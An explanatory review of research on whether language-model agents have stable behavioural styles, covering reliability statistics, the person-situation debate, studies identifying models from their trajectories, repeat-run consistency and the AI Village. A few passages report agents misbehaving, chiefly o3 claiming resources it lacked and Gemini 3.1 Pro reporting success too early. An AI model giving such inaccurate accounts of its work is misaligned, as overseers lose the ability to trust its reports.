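# Stable behavioural personas in language-model agents, and whether alignment training leaves lasting dispositions

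## What would it mean for a language model to have a stable disposition?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools and giving it a task, so that it can search files, write code, send messages or negotiate over many steps with little supervision. People who work with several of these agents often describe them like colleagues, saying that one plans before it acts, another escalates, and a third gives way as soon as a user objects. This impression has some basis, since Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, found measurable differences in working style between models in records of real tasks.

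A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from repeated behaviour. A behavioural style is a set of dispositions that together distinguish one model's agents from another's. If the dispositions belong to the model, testing an agent in the laboratory helps a developer predict how it will act for a customer, but if they come mostly from the prompt and the surroundings, the results may not hold when the instructions change. Developers also put considerable effort into training meant to give a model a particular character, and it isn't obvious that this training produces lasting dispositions.

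### From text predictor to agent

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large corpus, and it acquires most of its knowledge and abilities this way. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a fairly small model on 500 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on only 300,000 short conversations. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a sermon, a forum argument or a legal contract in the matching style. Minder and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the model learns to simulate the speakers in its corpus because guessing who is speaking helps it predict the next words.

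Developers then use alignment training to make the model behave as they intend. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer from each pair, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the language model without a second model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

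Some developers also train on a written constitution, which is a list of principles in plain language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced this method in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and generates the preference data that human raters would otherwise supply. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, contrasts this with the Model Spec of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The 2022 constitution was an input to training, and the model's behaviour was whatever the process produced. A model spec describes the behaviour the developer wants, so that outsiders can compare the model with the description.

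Character training applies the same methods to traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness. Lambert reproduces an account by Amanda Askell of Anthropic, in which a researcher writes down a trait and the model generates questions about it, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. The ranking serves as preference data. Lambert adds that the public literature had hardly explored these techniques by mid-2026. Outsiders therefore seldom know which traits a developer tried to instil, and have to infer them from the model's behaviour.

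Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt and its harness, neither of which changes the weights. The system prompt is text that the builder of an application places before the conversation, with instructions about role, rules and tone. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Every trajectory results from the model, prompt and harness together, so two commercial agents may behave differently only because their harnesses differ.

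### Three meanings of "persona"

Researchers use the word "persona" loosely, and arguments about whether personas are stable often turn on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

An assigned persona is a character or set of traits a prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a cautious auditor or a general in a war game. The default persona is the character the model shows when no prompt assigns one. For chat models this is usually the "Assistant", the helpful, polite character that alignment training aims to produce. Behavioural style, as defined above, is what an observer extracts from the record of an agent's actions, such as how often it checks its work, how soon it asks for help, and what it does after an insult.

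If a system prompt tells a coding agent to talk like a pirate, its vocabulary will change at once, but that is no evidence about whether it still runs the tests before it reports success. An experiment in which a prompt changes a model's voice shows that assigned personas work, but not whether the agent's working habits have also changed.

Lambert ranks the ways of changing a model's character by their effect and the effort they take. Prompting, which "gets shockingly far, but not stable", ranks lowest. Steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it runs, comes next. Training ranks highest because it writes the traits into the weights and is meant to leave a base persona underneath every conversation, though experiments have to establish how far it succeeds. A model's behavioural prior is the tendency it brings to a situation before the prompt and setting influence it.

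### Four tests of stability

"Stable" can mean several things too. It helps to put them in rising order of difficulty.

1. Repetition: the behaviour recurs when the same model receives exactly the same prompt and task again. This can fail, because models normally choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, and one early choice may send a long run down another path. A setting, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the randomness all but disappears, and agreement between runs then says very little, since the computer has only repeated a calculation.

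2. Rewording: the behaviour survives a change of phrasing that leaves the request alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a sensible condition here, which is that the variants must keep the task, the answer format and the method of scoring the same. "Please fix this bug" and "Could you repair this error?" meet the condition. An added line that tells the agent to be ruthless does not, because it changes the situation.

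3. Transfer: the behaviour carries over to other tasks. The difficulty lies in knowing what should count as the same behaviour. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, borrow an answer from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that different acts can express one trait if they serve the same function. An agreeable person may offer reassurance in one setting and a compromise in another. Likewise, a cautious agent might make a backup before it edits a database and ask a question before it sends an email.

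4. Pressure and further training: the behaviour persists when somebody works against it. A user may argue for an hour, an attacker may write prompts designed to break the model's character, or a developer may go on training the weights for another purpose.

The tests are ordered by how hard they usually are, but passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. An agent might hold a position against an hour of argument in one kind of task and never take that position in another. Success on a test therefore supports only a claim about what that test covers. Ten identical runs with the same outcome show that a model behaves consistently under one prompt, but not that it is cautious.

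### Dividing behaviour into parts

The first three tests correspond to parts of a simple statistical model. Let $y_{mpr}$ be the behaviour of model $m$ under prompt or task $p$ on run $r$. Then

$$y_{mpr} = \mu + a_m + b_p + (ab)_{mp} + e_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models, prompts and runs. The term $a_m$ is how far the model's average is from $\mu$, and $b_p$ is how far the prompt or task shifts all models alike. The interaction $(ab)_{mp}$ is how far this model departs from its usual behaviour under this particular prompt. The remainder, $e_{mpr}$, is noise that varies from run to run.

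In an invented example, models A and B are both agents that sometimes ask the user for permission before they act. Under prompt 1, A asks in 80% of runs and B in 40%. Under prompt 2, A asks in 70% and B in 30%. A's rate is 40 points higher than B's under both prompts, which is the model effect. Both rates are 10 points lower under prompt 2, which is the prompt effect. The interaction is zero because changing the prompt shifts both rates by the same amount.

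Researchers often sum up such data in one number, the intra-class correlation (ICC), the share of variation in a behaviour that lies between models rather than between runs of one model:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for variance. An ICC of 1 would mean that every run of a model comes out the same and only the models differ. An ICC of 0 would mean that the name of the model tells an observer nothing. For A and B the figure is only about 0.16, which looks surprisingly small for a gap of 40 points. The reason is that a single run either contains a request for permission or doesn't, so individual runs scatter widely around a rate of 70% or 40%. One run is poor evidence about which model produced it.

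Many runs are much better evidence, and a formula more than a century old gives the improvement. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, and William Brown published it separately in the same year. If single measurements have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ of them has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.16$ and 20 runs per model, $r_k$ comes to 0.79. It is higher than $r$ because averaging over 20 runs makes the averages more precise, even though the models are no more consistent from run to run.

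Split-half reliability uses the same Spearman–Brown formula. The researcher randomly divides the runs into two halves, averages each half for every model and task, and correlates the two sets of averages. Each half has only half the data, so the researcher corrects the correlation $r$ with the formula at $k = 2$, which gives $2r/(1+r)$. Zhao and colleagues repeated this over ten random splits and kept a behavioural feature only if the corrected figure reached 0.7 and its ICC was at least 0.10. An ICC of 0.10 is low for single runs, but by the formula it gives a reliability of 0.77 for an average of 30.

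It is easy to confuse the reliability of an average with the reliability of a single rating. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe a study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The investigator reported the reliability of the average of all 30 ratings, which was 0.90, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. The same mistake is easy to make when evaluating agents. An average over hundreds of runs can clearly separate two models, but a customer who starts an agent once gets only one run. Shrout and Fleiss also show that the intraclass correlation (ICC) has six forms, which give values from 0.17 to 0.91 on one small table of ratings, so an ICC means little unless its form is reported.

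Averaging also has limits. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the general theory of measurements with several sources of error, and in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) they judged the older theory of Spearman and Brown too simple for real data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* explains that, under this approach, using more test items, wordings and repeats reduces the error in measurements of language models. But repeating runs at one temperature with one scoring method does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of temperature and scoring method.

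Researchers also need repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt to separate the sources of variation. With only one run for each model and prompt, they cannot distinguish the interaction between the two from noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes of prompt move test scores, counts chance differences between runs as part of the prompt component, so that component is only an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. A reported share of "noise" may also not include all the variation between runs. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which divides up the variance of scores on reasoning problems, repeat effects account for just 0.6% in the comparison of models. This means that whole repeats have similar average scores, but it doesn't show how often two runs agree on the same item. Another 26.7% of the variance is unexplained, and a problem that a model solves on one run and fails on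 the next seems to belong there.

This arithmetic covers only part of the fourth test. A researcher can treat an hour of argument as one more value of $p$, like any other situation. But further training changes the weights, which in effect produces a new $m$. To find out whether a disposition survives training, the researcher has to check whether two different models share it.

### When the averages are equal

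With different invented figures, A asks permission in 80% of runs under prompt 1 and 20% under prompt 2, while B asks in 30% and 70%. Both models now average 50%, so the model effect disappears. The table shows how the variation between runs is divided in the two cases, assuming every model gets the same number of runs under each prompt.

| Source of variation | A 80/70, B 40/30 | A 80/20, B 30/70 |
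|---|---|---|
| Model | 16% | 0% |
| Prompt | 1% | 1% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 0% | 25% |
| Noise between runs | 83% | 74% |

In the second case, somebody who knows both the model and the prompt can predict behaviour better than in the first. With enough runs, a split-half test within each combination of model and prompt would also show high reliability. But a researcher who computes the ICC by model will get zero, and may conclude that A and B have no distinct character. A's behaviour can be stable while depending heavily on the prompt, because it varies with the prompt in a regular way that differs from B's.

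Psychologists debated for decades whether people behave consistently across situations. From the 1920s on, researchers assumed that a child who was more conscientious than others in the classroom would also be more conscientious on the playground and at home, and they looked for correlations across situations to confirm this. Mischel (1968), in *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed the results and found that correlations between a trait score and behaviour seldom rose above about 0.3, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained. Some psychologists and philosophers, known as situationists, went on to question whether character traits explain much at all. They could point to experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) extends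 this debate to language models and notes that many moral benchmarks assume a model has stable values to measure.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the critics were correlating single acts, which are bad measurements. He argued that people's behaviour proves consistent when it is averaged over many occasions. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a correlation of 0.2 between single situations becomes 0.83 between averages over 20 situations. Ed Diener and Randy Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found this pattern in reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Average levels tended to be highly stable, even though single responses were rarely very consistent.

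The reply is sound, but averaging over situations treats a person's variation between them as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, suspected that some of that variation was the personality itself. They compared this to weather forecasting. Averages show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied nothing else would never learn to forecast tomorrow's rain. Four decades after his 1968 book, Mischel wrote that he had accused researchers in it of looking for coherence in the wrong places, which is different from saying that there was none.

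The evidence came from a summer camp, where observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation, including a peer's teasing, a peer's friendly approach and a warning from an adult. The researchers then expressed each child's behaviour relative to what was normal in that situation. A child's pattern in one sample of occasions tended to resemble the pattern in another, which would not happen if traits were only average levels and the remaining variation were noise. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached him kindly. Another was most aggressive when a peer approached him kindly. Mischel and Shoda called such patterns "if … then" profiles, meaning that if a certain situation arises, then the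 person behaves in a certain way. The average correlation between a child's two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. These correlations are modest, but the first three are statistically significant at the 1% level and the last at the 5% level.

The second invented case is an if-then profile, a kind of pattern that common methods miss. The statistical model of Zhao and colleagues has terms for the task, the harness and the model but none for their interaction, and they discard any feature on which the ranking of models does not carry over between tasks. This is reasonable for finding general traits, but it would exclude a tendency as purely conditional as A's.

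To count as a disposition, an if-then profile has to pass the same tests of rewording and transfer as an unconditional disposition. Its "if" must hold for wordings and tasks that the researcher did not use to find it. If each prompt counted as its own situation, every model with fixed weights would have a perfectly stable profile, because its probability of asking permission is fixed for any exact prompt. But a list with one entry per prompt predicts nothing about the next prompt. Mischel and Shoda met the same difficulty in choosing their situations. Earlier studies had used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking, but a child's habits in woodworking predict little about the child's behaviour elsewhere. The camp study used features that recur in many places and matter to the children, such as who starts the contact and whether it is friendly. For an agent, comparable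 situations might be "when the action cannot be undone" or "when the user is wrong and insists". Minder and colleagues define a persona similarly: someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, provided that "persona and situation together predict behavior".

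## Do agents built on different models work in recognisably different ways?

A computer program can usually identify which model is running an agent from the agent's actions, if it already has records of that model working in the same harness. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* because a company selling access to one model could secretly supply another. They gave coding agents three kinds of small task, which tested whether the agent checks its edits, what it does when a command fails temporarily, and what it does when the specification and the tests conflict. Each task came in two versions, and the six resulting trajectories formed one sample of a model's behaviour. The program picked the right model out of 24 for 91% to 99% of samples, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Its balanced accuracy fell to about 80% when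 the test included related models that it had no record of.

Browser agents also behave in ways that help identify the model they are built on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) sent agents built on 14 models to Wikipedia and Amazon, where a script recorded their clicks, scrolls and key presses. A classifier trained to identify the model from these records had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of 45% for the hardest model and 96% for the easiest, compared with about 7% for guessing. The classifier relied mostly on timing, such as the pause before the first action, which may reflect the speed of a provider's servers more than the way a model works. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays and retrained the classifier, its score largely recovered because it used other details, such as where the agents clicked.

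A classifier can identify a model from any regular difference in behaviour, even a trivial one such as a habit of clicking slightly to the left of a button's centre. Users would not care about that habit. To find out whether agents differ in how they work, researchers have to measure habits that matter to users.

### From public records to behavioural traits

Zhao and colleagues looked for such habits in 345,667 trajectories that other researchers had published from 21 benchmarks, including programming, customer-service dialogue and research questions. They removed records that contained only results, runs too short to analyse and runs from unidentified harnesses. To keep heavily tested models from dominating, they took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, type of task and harness. This left 27,803 runs from 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. Just over half of these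 runs come from two collections on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, so the sample is less varied than it may appear.

Zhao and colleagues then used GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, to pick out up to three short quotations from each step of every run and assign each quotation to one of ten categories, such as planning, reasoning, executing or evaluating. From nearly 1.9 million labelled quotations, they calculated 211 functional features, which describe what an agent does. Some measure how often a category occurs and at what stage of the run, and others measure which categories occur together or follow each other. One feature, for example, is the probability that planning follows a step in which the agent evaluated something.

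The researchers measured language separately. After stripping out code, file paths and terminal output, they ran the remaining text through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in grammatical and psychological categories. This gave 107 linguistic features, such as the share of words that are "we" or that express certainty.

A raw difference between two models might only reflect where people had tested them. A model that appears mostly in a harness that demands a plan at every step will look like a keen planner. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once, to each feature:

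$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the value of the feature in run $i$, $\mu$ is a baseline, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the shifts due to task type, harness and model, and $e_i$ is what remains. They then subtracted the task and harness shifts from each run. If a harness raises the share of planning by ten points for every model, the method subtracts ten points from every run in that harness. The method requires more than one model per harness, so they dropped any harness that had run only one. It also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount.

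The adjusted features had to pass three filters:

1. Stability: the corrected split-half correlation, taken across all combinations of model and type of task, has to be at least 0.7. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.

2. Consistency across tasks: models that score high on a feature in one type of task should also score high in others. Zhao and colleagues correlated the models' averages for every pair of task types that shared at least four models, and required a mean correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118 features.

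3. Differences between models: the ICC has to be at least 0.10. This left 79 features, of which 31 are functional and 48 linguistic.

Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 for the second filter because correlations in research on human personality seldom exceed it, as Mischel found. The comparison favours the models, because Mischel's figure concerns behaviour in particular situations, while Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over many runs, which raises correlations. Many features are well above 0.3, including the share of planning (0.52) and the use of "we" (0.71).

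### Six factors

Features that rise and fall together across models may reflect a single underlying tendency, and factor analysis finds such groups of features. Zhao and colleagues found two factors that explain 78% of the variance in the functional features and four that explain 71% of the variance in the linguistic ones. These percentages describe differences between model averages, so they don't mean that 78% of what an agent does in a single run is predictable.

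| Factor | Behaviour of a high-scoring model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Writes down its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before it acts | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B, MiniMax M2.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V2.5 | The GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
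| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B | Most other models are near the average |

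Some of the names are misleading. A model that scores low on "responsible" tends to write "I" instead of "we" or "you" and to sound certain, but it isn't necessarily careless. "Talkative" describes the form of sentences, so a model can write very little and still score high. The functional factors are closer to what a user would notice. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, several models had the same command-line task in the same harness, and the build failed because the machine had no compiler. GPT-5.1 planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described its checks as it went along.

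To see whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out a different type each time. The planful and deliberate factors came back almost unchanged in every repetition. The absolutist factor, the weakest, changed a great deal without the software engineering tasks and disappeared without the dialogues.

Styles have also changed between model generations. Newer models tend to be more planful (correlation with release date 0.42) and less responsible (−0.68), energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). Even within one product line, the energetic score fell from 1.39 for Claude Opus 4 to −1.46 for Opus 4.8, where one unit is the standard deviation across models. A user accustomed to Opus 4 would find Opus 4.8 noticeably flatter in tone, so it makes more sense to attribute a style to a particular version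 than to "Claude Opus".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models for agent work in ways that reward terse, planned execution over conversation. This is plausible, but they did not compare training methods. They also write that planfulness directly aids success, based on a correlation of 0.38 between the two. More capable models might both plan more and succeed more, without the planning causing the success.

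### How much of the behaviour belongs to the model?

A feature can pass the ICC threshold of 0.10 even if 90% of the variation left after subtracting task and harness effects is between runs of the same model. The ICCs range from 0.10 to 0.36 for the functional features, with a median of 0.16, and from 0.11 to 0.49 for the linguistic features, with a median of 0.21. The word "we" has the highest ICC. So for all 79 features, most of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model.

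The differences are still real. An ICC of 0.16 corresponds to the 40-point gap between the invented agents A and B, which a regular user of both would surely notice. A single run is weak evidence about any one trait, but Wang and colleagues could identify models from only six runs because they combined many features and gave every model the same tasks in the same harness.

The labels are a more serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight trajectories. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11, and for reasoning the counts were 18 and 8. The planful and deliberate factors depend mainly on these two categories. An annotator that makes the same mistakes with every agent can still detect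 a real difference between them, and the filters suggest that there is one, but it is much less certain that "planning" is the right word for it. The linguistic factors avoid this problem because they are based on word counts, which require no judgement.

The published scores give another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries differ moderately on the planful factor (−0.69 and −0.03), but by three standard deviations on the absolutist factor (2.38 and −0.66). If both names refer to the same model, its absolutist score would depend more on which runs were sampled than on the model.

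Hidden reasoning could also distort the scores. Zhao and colleagues analysed an agent's reasoning as well as its messages, but a record can include only the reasoning that the developer makes visible. A model that plans in hidden reasoning would seem not to plan. This might help explain why almost all OpenAI models score below zero on the planful factor. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also scores low and doesn't reason before it answers.

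The paper has no section on limitations. Its evidence supports the claim that models have different average styles, which bear little relation to how the models describe themselves in personality tests. The evidence doesn't show where the styles come from, because the models differ in training data, size, alignment training and default settings, and a record of finished runs can't separate these causes.

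### Does a style carry over to another harness?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the traits hold across both tasks and harnesses, but they repeated their analysis leaving out each type of task in turn and never did the same for harnesses. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested directly whether traits hold across harnesses, using browser agents in one harness that showed the models only screenshots and another that also gave them the text of the page's code. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on agents in the other. When trained on both, it reached average F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.81.

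The models could therefore be told apart in both harnesses, but by different signs in each. Statistically, this is an interaction between model and harness, which the formula of Zhao and colleagues does not include. It resembles the "if … then" profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children, with the harness as the situation. Wang and colleagues built a separate set of reference behaviour for each harness, so their high accuracy doesn't show that a style carries over from one harness to another.

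The harness can strongly affect how a coding agent works. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), models in a harness that offers little more than a command line rely heavily on shell commands and short Python scripts to change files. They have less reason to do so when the harness supplies its own editing commands. Someone comparing agents in different harnesses might therefore mistake an effect of the available tools for a preference of the model.

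Some harnesses fix even the order of work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) measures how accurately an agent's next action can be predicted. For Agentless, a harness that follows a set procedure, the predictions were right 82% of the time, but this regularity comes from the software. For Moatless, which also constrains the model, they were right 73% of the time, only 8 points above a simple baseline. An agent built on Claude 3.5 that could choose its actions more freely was less predictable, at 50%, but this was 33 points above its baseline, and the regularity is more likely to come from the model.

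Differences in ability can also look like differences in working style. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares 126 combinations of harness and model on programming tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, weak models stop after short sequences while strong ones explore for more than 40 turns. The strong models may continue just because they can make progress for longer, rather than because they are more persistent.

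These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues if broad habits, such as announcing a plan, carry over between harnesses better than details such as where an agent clicks. None of these studies tests this possibility on the same agents.

### Running the same task again

Some of the variation within a model comes from differences between individual tasks, even after adjusting for task type. Two studies removed this source of variation by giving the same agent exactly the same task ten times.

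Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same input, so all variation came from the models. To measure how similar the order of tools was in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is two thirds. The average similarity was 0.87.

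The arguments that an agent passes to a tool, such as search terms or dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. That figure somewhat understates the agreement, because two runs that use different tools at the same step usually count as disagreeing about the arguments too. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Models differed significantly in how consistent their tool order was, but not in how consistent their arguments were. Most of the difference in tool order came from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

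High repeatability here is not strong evidence of character, since many tasks have one obvious solution. Any competent agent that has to schedule a meeting with Bob will use the calendar. Four requests were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which left more room for a model's own habits. Similarity on these requests fell to 0.79 for tool order and 0.52 for arguments.

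*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents on 200 questions whose answers require facts from several documents. The agents could search, open a document or give an answer. Across 8,000 runs, the average number of distinct action sequences per ten runs was 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

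Mehta then ran the same models on 50 programming tasks and measured how much the number of steps varied between runs. The models came out in the same order, which he takes as evidence that consistency is a stable property of a model. This evidence is modest, because four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. The models differed more in the average length of their runs. GPT-5 took about 10 steps, Llama 28, Claude 53 and Gemini 82, all in the same harness. On the questions, which were easier, all four had averaged between 4 and 5.5 steps.

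Technical settings can also make a model look steadier than it is. Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated itself in more than 99% of runs because the provider's interface wasn't applying the temperature setting properly. Mehta obtained the figure of 3.2 sequences after changing a second setting. Behaviour can also vary at temperature zero. In a smaller test at that setting, Llama averaged 2.3 sequences in five runs, while Claude and Gemini each produced one.

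Models that behaved consistently were more often right, with 82% to 87% of answers correct when a model took no more than two different paths, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. Much of this gap arises because easy questions make agents both consistent and correct. On the 36 hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 of the 61 cases in which the agent reliably reached a wrong answer. Such errors made up 61% of Claude's mistakes but only 25% of Llama's, so running the model again was least likely to reveal mistakes by Claude, the most consistent model.

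### Agents without an assignment

A clear task limits how far agents can differ, so their own tendencies may show more without one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agent's final response in one cycle became its input for the next.

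He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four it experimented on itself, and in the other seven it explored philosophical questions about its own nature. All three GPT-5 runs and all three o3 runs were projects, while all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophical. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had a mix of self-experiment and philosophical runs, and Grok 4 had one run of each pattern.

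Chance alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels among the models would give three or more models three identical labels only about once in 80 shuffles. But three runs are too few to measure precisely how strong any one model's tendency is. A model that turned to philosophy in just 37% of its runs would still do so in all three runs about one time in twenty. Labelling the runs also required judgement, since the Grok run that Szeider counted as a project was a simulation of emotions with what he calls philosophical undertones.

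He set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok varied even at zero. The instructions may also have affected the results. They described the agent as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and explained that it existed in cycles, which could itself invite reflection on its nature. With a plainer prompt, fewer agents might have turned to philosophy.

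The website AI Digest has watched agents for much longer in the AI Village, which it started in April 2025. Agents built on models from several developers share a group chat and use computers to pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money. These observations are uncontrolled, because the agents influence each other, the goals change, and each agent has one long history instead of a set of comparable runs.

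The observers nevertheless noticed marked differences. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how o3 often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and imagined resources it didn't have, including a phone and a budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Their successors in the village, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not behave like this. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports a similar change between GPT-4.1, which kept repeating itself, and GPT-5.4, which had a new habit of repeatedly searching the village's history. These changes agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that styles change between generations. The resemblance between o3's spreadsheets and the projects it started in Szeider's experiment may be accidental, because with so many anecdotes to choose from, some will match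 by chance.

The village's setup can also shape an agent's character. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* explains that the agents write their own memory files and condense them when they get too long. An early accident can stay in the file and influence what the agent does for weeks, so two agents built on the same model might develop different habits. Not every difference comes from the model's choices. AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* attributes the ranking of models by chattiness mostly to connection speed and the harness.

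Even the descriptions of the agents may be unreliable. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes that agent as a tireless implementer that tends to report success a little early, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the summary, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes. The same page counts 197,111 computer actions over 1,166 hours. To test whether the habit comes from the model, someone could check the agent's reports of success against those actions, then see whether several new Gemini agents with empty memories develop it too.

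## Do distinct characters appear in strategic games and simulated societies?

Models are easier to compare in games than in the AI Village, because every model plays by the same rules and chooses from a fixed list of moves. A model's character can also show more in games than in most office tasks, because the best move depends on what the other player will do.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

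In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Usually, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. In a single round, defecting always earns a player more than cooperating, even though two cooperators do better than two defectors. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects can lose more points in later rounds than they gain at once. In 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated games and found biases towards cooperation or defection that varied between models.

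Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, took this further with seven tournaments. In six of them, a model from OpenAI and one from Google played against each other and against ten simple programs, such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's previous move. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the programs. The prompt gave each model the rules, the match history and the goal of maximising its total score, and the model had to explain each move before making it. The language models made nearly 32,000 moves. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases the highest-scoring players increased in number while the lowest-scoring ones decreased.

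After every round, the match ended with a fixed probability, which the models knew. This probability determines whether cooperation or defection earns more. Against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, a player who always cooperates earns $3/(1-\delta)$ points on average, and one who always defects earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the match continues after each round. Cooperation therefore earns more when $\delta$ is above one half. The tournaments used ending probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, so against this opponent cooperation earns more in the first two cases and defection in the third.

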